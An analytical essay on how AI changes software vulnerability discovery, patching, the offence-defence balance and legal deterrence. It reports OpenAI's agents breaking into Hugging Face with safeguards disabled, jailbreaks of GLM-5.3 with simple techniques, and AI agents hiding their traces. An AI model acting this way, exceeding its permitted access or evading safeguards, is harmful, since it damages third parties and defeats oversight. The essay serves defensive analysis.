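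By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps the details secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch appears, so that users can update first. The secrecy protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. An attacker could have found them too.

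AI saves maintainers the most trouble by checking whether suspected flaws are real. The security firm Forescout used AI agents to search for flaws in a program that runs login pages for public Wi-Fi. The search produced 72 alerts, and the agents discarded 66 of them as false. Another agent, which could attack a running copy of the program, discarded four more. The remaining two were real and previously unknown. However, the agents missed a flaw that a model had found from a simple instruction, because the scanning tools that supplied the alerts could not follow data from one programming language into another.

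A patch is harder to check than an exploit because it has to block every input that triggers the flaw and leave everything else working. Software can check a patch by rerunning the input that exposed the flaw and then running the program's existing tests. But a patch that switched off uploads on Harrow's document server would pass the first check, and would also pass the second if nobody had written a test for uploads.

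### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested how much of this work machines could do alone. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, much longer than the four hours of computing that Adkins, Evron and Schneier mention. *SoK*, a study of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), reports that each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, mostly variations on past flaws.

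In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, or 68% of those planted and 80% of those found. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37% and patched 25%. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) also reports 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and 11 patches for real flaws. All 11 were for Java programs, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The systems patched none of the six real flaws in C, the main language of the Linux kernel. On the planted flaws, they did about equally well in both languages.

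DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task. The slides list four kinds of successful task: an input that triggers a flaw, a patch, a correct judgement of someone else's bug report, or a bundle that links such results. The $152 is therefore not the average cost of a repair. The teams spent about $359,000 altogether, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. That figure overstates the cost to a single user, because seven teams were doing the same work.

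The scoring favoured repair, with up to six points for a patch and up to two for an input that triggered a flaw. Late submissions earned as little as half. The organisers tested each patch against the triggering inputs of all seven teams, so a patch that blocked only one of those inputs would fail. However, a team lost only about 6% of its score on a challenge if half its submissions were wrong, an error rate that a volunteer maintainer would probably tolerate less. The organisers also supplied a ready-made way to feed inputs to each program, and teams did not have to persuade anyone to accept their patches.

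DARPA then paid the finalists to apply their systems to software in use. By March 2026, they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reports. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, which came second, told the publication that a company might spend $50,000 or $75,000 searching for flaws with Claude without realising it. The finalists' tools cost much less to run, though Trail of Bits and its rivals benefit from that comparison.

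### Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software early access to Claude Mythos Preview, so they could repair their code before attackers had a comparable model. Within weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

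Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Two months earlier, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) had reported 22 flaws found in two weeks with an older model. Mozilla could move quickly because it controls the code, and companies that repair their own software have the same advantage. Anthropic's *Claude Security*, a tool for such companies, drafts patches that a person must approve. Customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

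Flaws in open-source software are harder to repair because the people who find them rarely have the authority to change the code. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of its reports to open-source projects. OpenAI runs a similar effort, Patch the Planet, with Trail of Bits as part of its Daybreak programme. The table compares the results at the start of November 2026, using the dashboard and OpenAI's *Daybreak*.

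| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 680 | 65 |
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 | 1,885 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Not listed |
| Patches written by the programme | Not listed | 661 |
| Flaws patched, or patches accepted, by maintainers | 629 | 458 |
| Patches installed on users' machines | Not counted | Not counted |

Maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported. OpenAI's accepted patches equal 24% of the issues it identified. The percentages have different bases, but maintainers can probably deal with a tested patch faster than a description of a problem. OpenAI's programme has also sped up. In August, it listed 858 issues, 263 patches and 143 acceptances. The share of patches that maintainers accepted has since risen from 54% to 69%.

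The backlog of unpatched flaws that Anthropic has reported is growing. On 22 May, Anthropic's dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches, which left about 1,500 unpatched. By November, nearly 4,500 were unpatched. Maintainers had fixed about 100 a month in between, and at that rate they would need almost four years to clear the existing reports alone. Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers publish without an announcement, so the true backlog is somewhat smaller.

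The last row of the table matters most to a company like Harrow. Anthropic warns that users may not have widely installed a patch even when it is in the official code. The intruder at Harrow gained administrator rights through a flaw that the software's maker had published a fix for two months earlier. That flaw would count as a success in both companies' figures.

Google introduced its own flaw-finding agent, Big Sleep, in 2024, according to SC Media. Google also has to deal with flaws that other companies find, including two that OpenAI's researchers found in Chrome's V8 engine. It had fixed one of the two by August.

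### Disputes over the figures

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic asked the public to trust figures it would not explain. He also rejected the claim that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has since published more. Before it reveals a flaw, it posts a hash of the details so outsiders can later confirm it has not changed its account.

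Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a firm that sells information about vulnerabilities, found that Anthropic's counts of patched flaws did not match. In late summer 2026, its dashboard showed 421, while its detailed list showed 202. In November, Anthropic corrected several totals downwards. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported flaws were duplicates of its other findings.

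The outside security firms that Anthropic pays to check its findings confirmed 94% of those they reviewed. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, confirmed only one of five findings from Mythos Preview as a vulnerability. Three were false and one was a harmless bug. Five findings are too few to overturn a rate based on more than 6,000, but the two groups also count differently. Anthropic's 94% includes findings that are of little use to a maintainer, either because someone had already reported the flaw or because the maintainer will probably never fix it, for example when no outsider can reach it.

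### The load on maintainers

Much open-source software depends on small teams, often of volunteers. These teams were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-generated reports before the large programmes began, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. HackerOne, which runs schemes that reward people for reporting flaws, paused some of its bounties as AI increased the number of flaws found.

Anthropic's policy is to match its reports to what maintainers can handle, have people review them, and suggest fixes where possible. In practice, it had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly, without an outside firm's check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for unchecked findings. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 of them. Some of the rest were duplicates, but many were real flaws that nobody had yet had time to report. A shortage of people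 therefore slows both the reporting of flaws and maintainers' handling of the reports.

Maintainers use severity ratings to decide what to fix first, so exaggerated ratings make their queue harder to prioritise. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, by Garrity's count.

A single AI search for flaws can create a lot of review work. After searching the Linux kernel, OpenAI generated a patch for each of the 948 flaws that its agents had exploited. Reviewing them at an hour each would take one person about 24 working weeks. The kernel's many maintainers are each responsible for part of the code, so they can share the work, and OpenAI reports that they are moving quickly. However, Fadilpašić reported that a third of the flaws were already under public discussion, so some 300 of the patches may have duplicated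 work in progress.

The maintainers were already busy before the 948 patches arrived. *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc2* (2026) reproduces an announcement that a test version of Linux had more patches than usual, "probably due to AI tooling". Even accepted patches do not reach most users directly, because most users run a version of Linux that a phone maker or software distributor has adapted, and that company has to copy each patch into its own version. Companies that wait before copying patches pick up fewer new bugs but leave known flaws open for longer.

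### Equipment that nobody can easily update

Hospital scanners and water pump controllers may stay in service for decades. They often use customised hardware and software, and their owners cannot test a patch without stopping the machine and sometimes cannot install one at all. Forescout describes industrial and medical devices as often unmanaged and unpatched.

AI could help with testing, because the systems from DARPA's contest had to check their own patches. Andrew Carney, who managed the contest, told Cybersecurity Dive that conversations with infrastructure operators are mostly about this ability. Few operators have signed up. Theori, which finished third, had agreements with fewer than five. Some operators thought their own staff were enough, and others wanted the help but could not get permission.

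Trail of Bits has had more success with medical devices in a project with the US health department, but it had to build a new system for that project. The devices' software usually comes only in compiled form, which is much harder for AI models to read than source code.

Owners who cannot patch a machine can still make it harder to reach, for example by separating it from the internet and requiring a second proof of identity at login. Anthropic recommends protections like these to everyone because they do not depend on a patch arriving in time.

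### Hurried patches and the outages of November 2026

A patch can also do harm. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft's email and office services, JPMorgan Chase's payments, some Apple services and an internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA). A fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. Many people suspected a common cause.

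In the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) found no common cause for the outages. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, but did not say what the fix was for. It said that AI was not responsible.

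The NSA outage has the clearest connection with AI. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and governments urged everyone to update. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some NSA systems did "not come back up" after this patching. The NSA mentioned only routine maintenance.

The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes experts who consider hurried patching a likely factor in several recent outages. Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells automated security testing, said emergency patches reach core systems within hours, often without full testing. This explanation is plausible, but apart from the NSA case, the evidence for it is mostly that the outages coincided with the surge in patches.

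Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year before. If each patch had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an outage, installing 60 patches would carry a risk of about 6%, and installing 1,200 a risk of about 70%. No customer needs all of Microsoft's patches, so the real increase is smaller, but installing many patches can be a serious risk even when each one is fairly safe. Patches written by AI may add to that risk. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is "not quite as good" at fixing bugs as at exploiting them.

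Delaying patches is also dangerous, because attackers can use a model like Mythos Preview to build exploits from recent ones. The Atlantic Council, an American policy institute, reports that this took hours in Anthropic's experiments and cost roughly $2,000 per exploit. An organisation that tests every patch for a month before installing it gives attackers that long to build an exploit.

The best solution is to install some patches sooner than others. Of about 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, attackers are known to have exploited 1,363, or 1.4%, according to VulnCheck figures reported by the Straits Times. An organisation can install patches for those flaws, and for any machine that faces the internet, within hours, and test the others properly first. It can also try an urgent patch on a few machines before installing it everywhere. But the 1.4% leaves out attacks that nobody noticed,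 and it will probably rise as exploits become easier to develop.

### Detecting and investigating attacks

Some intruders will get in before defenders patch the flaw, and AI can help to catch them. At Harrow, the malformed request, the unfamiliar program and the technician's login from abroad appeared in different records, and none of them was alarming alone. A language model can analyse all three kinds of record and flag the events as possibly related. Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion by OpenAI's agents in much the same way.

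Combining signals matters because real attacks are rare. Suppose a company records a million events a day, and ten belong to an intrusion. A model that flags all ten and one in a thousand of the others will raise about 1,010 alerts, about 1,000 of them false. If the model can group the ten events into a single incident, an analyst has a reasonable chance of noticing the intrusion.

AI can also help defenders stop fraud. In one case Anthropic describes, an impostor broke into a bank customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop a $1.5 million transfer.

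After an intrusion, investigators need to read thousands of commands and work out what each one did. Hugging Face's staff first gave this job to commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and exploit code. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's complaint that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

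The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own hardware. This also meant that the stolen passwords and keys in the logs never had to leave Hugging Face's systems. The attacking agents had been running with their usual cyber safeguards switched off.

### Safeguards and access for defenders

An investigator and an attacker might paste the same exploit into a model and ask how it works. A filter that judges only the text has to refuse both or help both. Considering the task as well works somewhat better, since explaining a command found in a log is usually less dangerous than writing a new exploit. But an explanation also helps an attacker who has stolen an exploit.

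AI companies have therefore begun to check who is asking for help with security work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use its models without some of the safeguards against cyber misuse. Through Daybreak Access, OpenAI gives verified defenders more permissive models, but limits what they may work on and oversees them more closely. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* reports that OpenAI restricted its specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber to verified defenders and added monitoring.

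Willison considers the attack on Hugging Face the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms security. The large companies in Glasswing had months to use a model that smaller defenders could not obtain. Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme only after the attack. Many organisations will likewise discover during an emergency that they need access, when they cannot wait for approval.

Opening the programmes to everyone would defeat their purpose, and each new verified defender adds an account that an attacker could steal. The attacker could then use the permissive model, at least until monitoring caught him. Restriction is most justified while no open-weight model can do the same work, because attackers who are refused cannot get the same help elsewhere.

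Price also keeps defenders from using AI. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for local governments, community banks, infrastructure operators, non-profit organisations and open-source maintainers. The subsidy would help a small organisation search its software for flaws, but the organisation would still need people to install the patches.

Before an incident, an organisation can apply for verified access and set up an open-weight model on its own machines. Hugging Face had to set one up during an incident. Such a model will read the logs, though it may be weaker than the best commercial ones.

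## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Attackers and defenders can often use the same AI model, so a better model helps both. The offence–defence balance concerns which of them an advance helps more. The term comes from international relations, where scholars used it to judge how likely states were to attack one another. Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that in cybersecurity the term can refer to money spent, damage done, the power to threaten a rival, or the inconvenience of remembering thirty passwords. An advance can favour attackers on some of these measures and defenders on others.

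Lohn collected nine common arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and considered how AI might change each. He concluded that the field is too varied for a single answer and called his assessments preliminary. For software flaws, however, a natural measure is the number that attackers know about and can still use on a typical system.

### The arguments

Software makers can search their own code for flaws before anyone else sees it. If a maker finds a flaw before release, nobody has to install a patch. This head start is smaller for open-source software, which attackers can read as soon as developers publish it. AI is also reducing the head start for closed-source software. Mythos Preview, for example, built Windows exploits without access to the source code.

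Defenders also benefit because a program that nobody changes contains a limited number of flaws. Each repair leaves fewer, so a thorough enough search should eventually leave attackers with nothing to find. Defenders can't easily tell how close they are to that point. A search of Firefox with Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many flaws as a search with an older model two months earlier. The earlier search had clearly missed most of the flaws, and the later one may have too.

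A single patch to a program can protect every user who installs it, whereas an attacker has to break into each victim's system. A few hours of a maintainer's work can therefore prevent thousands of attacks.

The best-known argument that attackers gain more is that defenders must close every path, while an attacker needs only one. This is true when there is a single barrier, but many systems have several that an attacker must get through. The intruder at Harrow, the fictional freight company, needed two software flaws and a carelessly stored password, and fixing any one of the three would have blocked that route. Lohn lists both arguments, that attackers need only one success and that they must penetrate all defences.

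Attackers can also tolerate more failure than defenders can. An exploit that works one time in ten is valuable to a thief who can try it on a hundred companies, but no hospital would accept a patch that breaks one scanner in ten. Models therefore become useful to attackers before they are reliable enough for defenders.

Unchanged code has a limited number of flaws, but new code adds more. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) warn about software that people with little programming experience create with AI, some of which ends up in companies' systems. A model could check this software for flaws, but only if someone asks it to.

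Finally, a patch protects the people who install it, but it also reveals the flaw it fixes, which attackers can then use to break into unpatched machines.

All these premises are at least partly true. The disagreement is mostly about how much each one matters, which depends on how many of the same flaws attackers and defenders find and how quickly users install the fixes.

### A simple model

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software on a typical system has 1,000 flaws. Attackers find half of them, and defenders, who search independently, find 80%. Defenders therefore find about 400 of the 500 flaws that attackers found and miss the other 100. If the system's owner installs half of the fixes, attackers can use the 200 flaws left unfixed and the 100 that defenders missed, or about 300 in total. If the owner installs 90% of the fixes, attackers can use about 140.

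In general, the number of flaws that attackers know about and can still use is

*N* × *a* × (1 − *c* × *s*)

where *N* is the number of flaws, *a* is the share that attackers find, *c* is the share of the attackers' flaws that defenders also find, and *s* is the share of fixes that the owner installs. Overlap between the two searches raises *c*, and patch delay lowers *s*.

| Assumption | Usable flaws if the owner installs half of the fixes | Usable flaws if the owner installs 90% |
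|---|---|---|
| Defenders search independently and find 80% | 300 | 140 |
| Defenders find everything that attackers find | 250 | 50 |
| Defenders search independently, and attackers learn from every fix | 500 | 180 |

When owners install half of the fixes, a perfect search by defenders removes 50 usable flaws, while faster installation removes 160. When owners install 90% of the fixes, a perfect search removes 90 flaws, more than the 40 that installing the remaining 10% would remove.

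The last row adds the flaws that attackers learn about from patches. Defenders find 400 flaws that attackers missed, and attackers can identify them from the published fixes. If attackers can exploit them all and owners install half of the fixes, attackers gain another 200 usable flaws, for a total of 500, the same number as if defenders had never searched. This is an extreme case. Mythos Preview built exploits from eight of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and at that rate attackers would gain about 89 flaws instead of 200.

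Defenders who fix a great many flaws may also see little benefit until they have fixed nearly all of them. Suppose each usable flaw has an independent 1% chance of giving an intruder a way into a particular system. With 300 such flaws, the chance of at least one way in is 95%. It is still 92% with 250 flaws and 76% with 140, and it falls to 39% with 50.

### When both sides search harder

The model above holds the amount of searching fixed, but AI increases it for both attackers and defenders. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, whose work Lohn cites, found that growing investment by both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later. They called this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

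If both sides are equally good at searching and owners install every fix at once, the number of flaws attackers can exploit rises and then falls as both sides improve. When each side finds 10% of the 1,000 flaws, attackers know 100 and defenders have fixed ten of those, which leaves 90. When each finds half, 250 are left. When each finds 90%, attackers know 900 but defenders have fixed 810 of those, which again leaves 90.

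| Share of flaws that each side finds | Usable flaws if owners install all fixes | If they install 90% | If they install half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 91 | 95 |
| 50% | 250 | 275 | 375 |
| 90% | 90 | 171 | 495 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 500 |

Slow installation of fixes can prevent the later, defensive phase. If owners install half of the fixes or fewer, more searching by both sides never reduces the number of usable flaws. Even if owners install 90% of the fixes, a complete search leaves 100 usable flaws, slightly more than when neither side could find much.

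The Firefox results suggest that defenders were recently near the top of this table. If the older model found 22 flaws and its successor found 271 more, the first search caught less than a tenth of the flaws present. This is only a rough indication because the searches also differed in length. Nobody knows how many flaws remain.

### How often two searches find the same flaw

Attackers don't publish lists of the flaws they know, so it is hard to measure how much their searches overlap with defenders'. Perhaps the best single case is from July 2025, when Google's Big Sleep agent identified a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that only attackers knew about. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the maintainers could patch it before anyone exploited it. One success doesn't show how often defenders find flaws that attackers already know, though, and defenders rarely learn of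 the ones they missed.

A third of the flaws in OpenAI's Linux search were already under public discussion, so somebody else had found them first. If defenders found only a third of the attackers' flaws in the model above, faster patching that raised installation from 50% to 90% would only reduce the number of flaws attackers could use from about 417 to 350, because most of the attackers' flaws would have no patch. The true overlap between searches may well be higher, since the one-third figure counts only public discoveries. But many of the people who made those discoveries were probably trying to fix Linux, and attackers may search differently.

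Attackers and defenders should find more of the same flaws if they use similar models. McIntosh found that an open-weight model could find the same Windows zero-day that frontier models had found for him. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes a private test in which models look for vulnerabilities that the testers' own team had already discovered, including one that let an intruder take over accounts at a major American bank. GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, did better on this test than Anthropic's Opus 4.6. In both cases, the testers knew there was a flaw to find. The results therefore show that different models can find the same flaw, but not how often they would do so when searching unfamiliar code.

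Human reviewers and AI models do not always find the same vulnerabilities. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*, one of the zero-days Forescout found using AI was in code its analysts had already examined by hand. A company that relies on human review may therefore miss much of what an attacker with a good model would find.

Overlap between searches also helps to estimate how many flaws are left. If two independent searches each find 100 flaws and have 50 in common, each has found about half of all the flaws, so there are probably about 200 in total. Two runs of the same model would overlap more than independent searches, so the estimate would be too low and the software would look safer than it is.

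### From fix to exploit

Even if defenders find the same flaws as attackers, they have to get fixes to users before attackers have a working exploit, and AI has shortened the time defenders have to do this. Mythos Preview built exploits from recent patches within hours. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited one flaw about four days before the fixed version came out, so even users who updated immediately would have been vulnerable during those four days.

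A company that takes 40 days to install a patch is exposed for ten days if attackers need 30 days to develop an exploit, and for almost all 40 if they need five hours. Installing the patch in 20 days would eliminate the exposure to the slower attackers but only halve the exposure to the faster ones.

These laboratory times show how quickly an attack could follow a fix, not how quickly attacks usually do. Attackers are known to have exploited only 1.4% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. A 40-day delay therefore does no visible harm for most flaws, but even a day may be too long for the few that attackers exploit. A company often cannot tell in advance which flaws those will be.

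### How long defenders keep the best models to themselves

The model assumes that defenders find more flaws than attackers do. AI companies have tried to bring this about by giving defenders early access to their strongest AI models. The advantage lasts until attackers can use a comparable one, most likely an open-weight model without effective safeguards.

In July 2026, Britain's AISI and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release as an open-weight model. Kimi K3 achieved code execution on none of the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, the collection of known Chrome flaws, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On AISI's 32-step corporate range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5.

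Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. A one-in-ten success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. The agencies had disabled the closed models' safeguards for the comparison, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

The gap soon narrowed. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and reported, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, that it scored 84.5% on a test of finding and confirming flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so GLM-5.3 did not necessarily take control in more than half of the tasks. Kimi K3 had scored 32% without taking control in any.

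Defenders benefit if open-weight models catch up at finding flaws before they catch up at exploiting them, because a defender can repair a flaw without a working exploit. But the gap in exploitation may already be small. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. GLM-5.3 did less well at long operations. Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, whereas GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

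Researchers disagree about how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months for the models available in early summer, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2, released in June, about as skilled as Opus 4.6, released in February. For GLM-5.3, AsiaOne reports a NIST estimate of around four months, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines several benchmarks.

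Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so a lag of four months would put GLM-5.3 level with it, while a lag of six or seven months would put GLM-5.3 level with the much weaker models of the previous winter. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) favour the four-month lag, writing in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but NIST's estimate supports their view. GLM-5.3's weaker results on long operations suggest that it has caught up more in building exploits than in running whole intrusions.

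A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, the best closed models can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as those that open-weight models four to seven months behind can complete. However, defenders cannot rely on this lead to protect a flaw they have found but not fixed, because attackers can find it too once they have a capable enough model, even if better models exist.

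A four-month lead gives defenders time to find many flaws, but often not enough time to fix them. If a fix takes 80 days from discovery to installation, as in the invented example of Harrow's document server, defenders with a 120-day lead must find a flaw in the first 40 days to fix it before the lead ends. The real programmes were even slower. At the start of November, more than two months after GLM-5.3 came out, nearly 4,500 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no known patch.

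Attackers may not have to wait for open-weight models, because they can steal accounts or trick a hosted model into helping, though this seems harder than using GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time with simple techniques that did not work against Claude models with safeguards. Open-weight models are also cheap. AISI estimated that a long attempt at its corporate range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

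Defenders can lose access too. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. For nearly three weeks, defenders abroad who relied on that model had to use something weaker, while the order did not affect attackers using open-weight models.

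### The transition and the long run

Old software is particularly at risk now. It contains flaws that people have overlooked for years, and attackers and defenders have both just acquired much better ways to find them, but repairs remain slow. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

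Defenders are better off once software makers routinely use strong models to search their products for flaws before release. If a maker removes a flaw at that stage, it never reaches customers, so attackers can't exploit delays in patching or learn about the flaw from a patch. In the table above, this is like moving towards the column in which owners install every fix.

Some flaws will still get through. Suppose new versions of a system's software bring 20 such flaws a month. The system will have about 100 open flaws at any time if each stays open for five months, but only about 20 if each stays open for one. Quick repair therefore remains important even as the search improves, unless the makers find every flaw before release.

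Attackers will also have models that did not exist when the software came out. A program that passed every search in 2026 may contain flaws that only a model from 2028 can find. Its maker can search again with the newer model, but only if the maker still exists and supports the program.

The view that defence will win in the long run is therefore plausible for software that is maintained and quickly updated, but weak for everything else. The theory also provides no estimate of how long the transition will last.

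### Well-funded organisations and neglected systems

Even if AI helps one side more on average, its effects may differ widely between organisations. Rebecca Slayton, who studies the balance between offence and defence in cybersecurity, has argued that this balance depends on what it costs to build and manage an organisation's capabilities, and that these costs are spread unevenly. Woodward and Rogoyski apply her argument to AI and conclude that well-resourced defenders may gain while those already behind fall further back.

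The model gives a similar result. Suppose a bank installs 90% of fixes and a small hospital installs 20%. When each side finds 10% of the flaws, attackers can exploit 91 flaws at the bank and 98 at the hospital, so installing fewer fixes makes little difference. When each side finds 90%, attackers can exploit 171 at the bank and 738 at the hospital.

Cheaper attacks also make more victims profitable. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main danger of advanced AI in cybersecurity is that it could sharply reduce the cost of attack stages that used to need scarce experts. A thief who expects to make $5,000 from a small company will not spend $20,000 on expert labour to break in. If the break-in costs $500, the attack is worthwhile, even though the company's data is no more valuable than before.

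AI does not reduce the small company's costs by nearly as much, because people still have to install the patches and deal with whatever breaks. A large bank has staff for this and can spread the cost of a security team over many systems. IBM found that organisations that use AI extensively for security save more than $2 million per breach on average, though these organisations probably also have better security in other ways.

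Many attacks do not need sophisticated exploits. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the AI-run campaigns known by August 2026 relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. They conclude that AI does not yet get attackers into organisations whose basic security is sound. The laboratory attacks on fully updated browsers and phones make that conclusion less certain for valuable targets, whose owners have to expect zero-days. For a company like Harrow, replacing exposed passwords and installing two-month-old patches would still stop many intruders.

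Well-defended organisations can still be put at risk by poorly defended ones. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an application that a customer of another company had left open to the internet. A bank may also share its data with a supplier that patches its software once a year, and an attacker who wants the data can attack the supplier instead of the bank.

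## What this means for enforcing regulation

An organisation that cannot keep every intruder out relies partly on the law to discourage them. Suppose an offender cares only about money and is risk-neutral, which means that he treats a 10% chance of losing $10 million like a certain loss of $1 million. By the same calculation as for an AI henchman, a penalty *S* deters him from pursuing a gain *g* only if

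*p* × *S* ≥ *g*

where *p* is the chance that he actually pays the penalty. Somebody has to detect the act, trace it to him and prove it, so

*p* = detection × attribution × proof

Each factor is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded. The table shows two invented cases, each with a gain of $1 million.

| | Detection | Attribution | Proof | *p* | Smallest penalty that deters |
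|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good records, ordinary intruder | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.24 | About $4.2 million |
| An AI agent hides its traces | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.03 | About $33 million |

The necessary penalty rises eightfold between the two cases, even though no factor falls by more than 60%, because the factors are multiplied together. Improving the weakest factor by a given amount raises *p* the most. In the second case, ten percentage points more attribution would raise *p* from 0.03 to 0.045, whereas ten points more proof would raise it only to 0.036.

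### Why fines cannot grow without limit

A legislature could try to make up for a low probability of punishment with enormous fines, but offenders cannot pay more than they have. If a company worth $10 million has a 3% chance of paying, even a fine of the full $10 million deters it only from violations that would gain it up to $300,000. Prison adds to the threat for individuals if they live where a court can reach them.

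Very large penalties also do harm. Investigators sometimes accuse the wrong person, as they might have accused the technician whose password the intruder used at Harrow. And if a small theft carries a ruinous fine, a thief has little reason not to steal more.

A higher penalty also makes concealment more valuable. With a $33 million fine, lowering *p* from 0.03 to 0.02 saves the offender $330,000 on average. If an AI agent can do that for a few hundred dollars of computing, concealment may offset some of the higher fine's deterrent effect.

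The formula applies differently to accidents. OpenAI had nothing to gain when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so a penalty could only have affected how carefully it ran its tests. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of such an incident from 10% to 2%. If the company considers only the penalty, the precaution pays for itself when 0.08 × *p* × *S* is at least $2 million. The penalty *S* must then be at least about $104 million if *p* is 0.24, or about $833 million if *p* is 0.03.

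A fine does not deter an AI system that has no accountable principal. The system may own nothing that a court could take, and threatening to delete it works only if it values its own survival and considers the risk. *Law-Following AI* points out that people obey the law partly because they respect it and partly because they fear the consequences. An AI agent may have neither motive. The law can still punish whoever built or released the system, if investigators can find them.

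### Records under the EU AI Act

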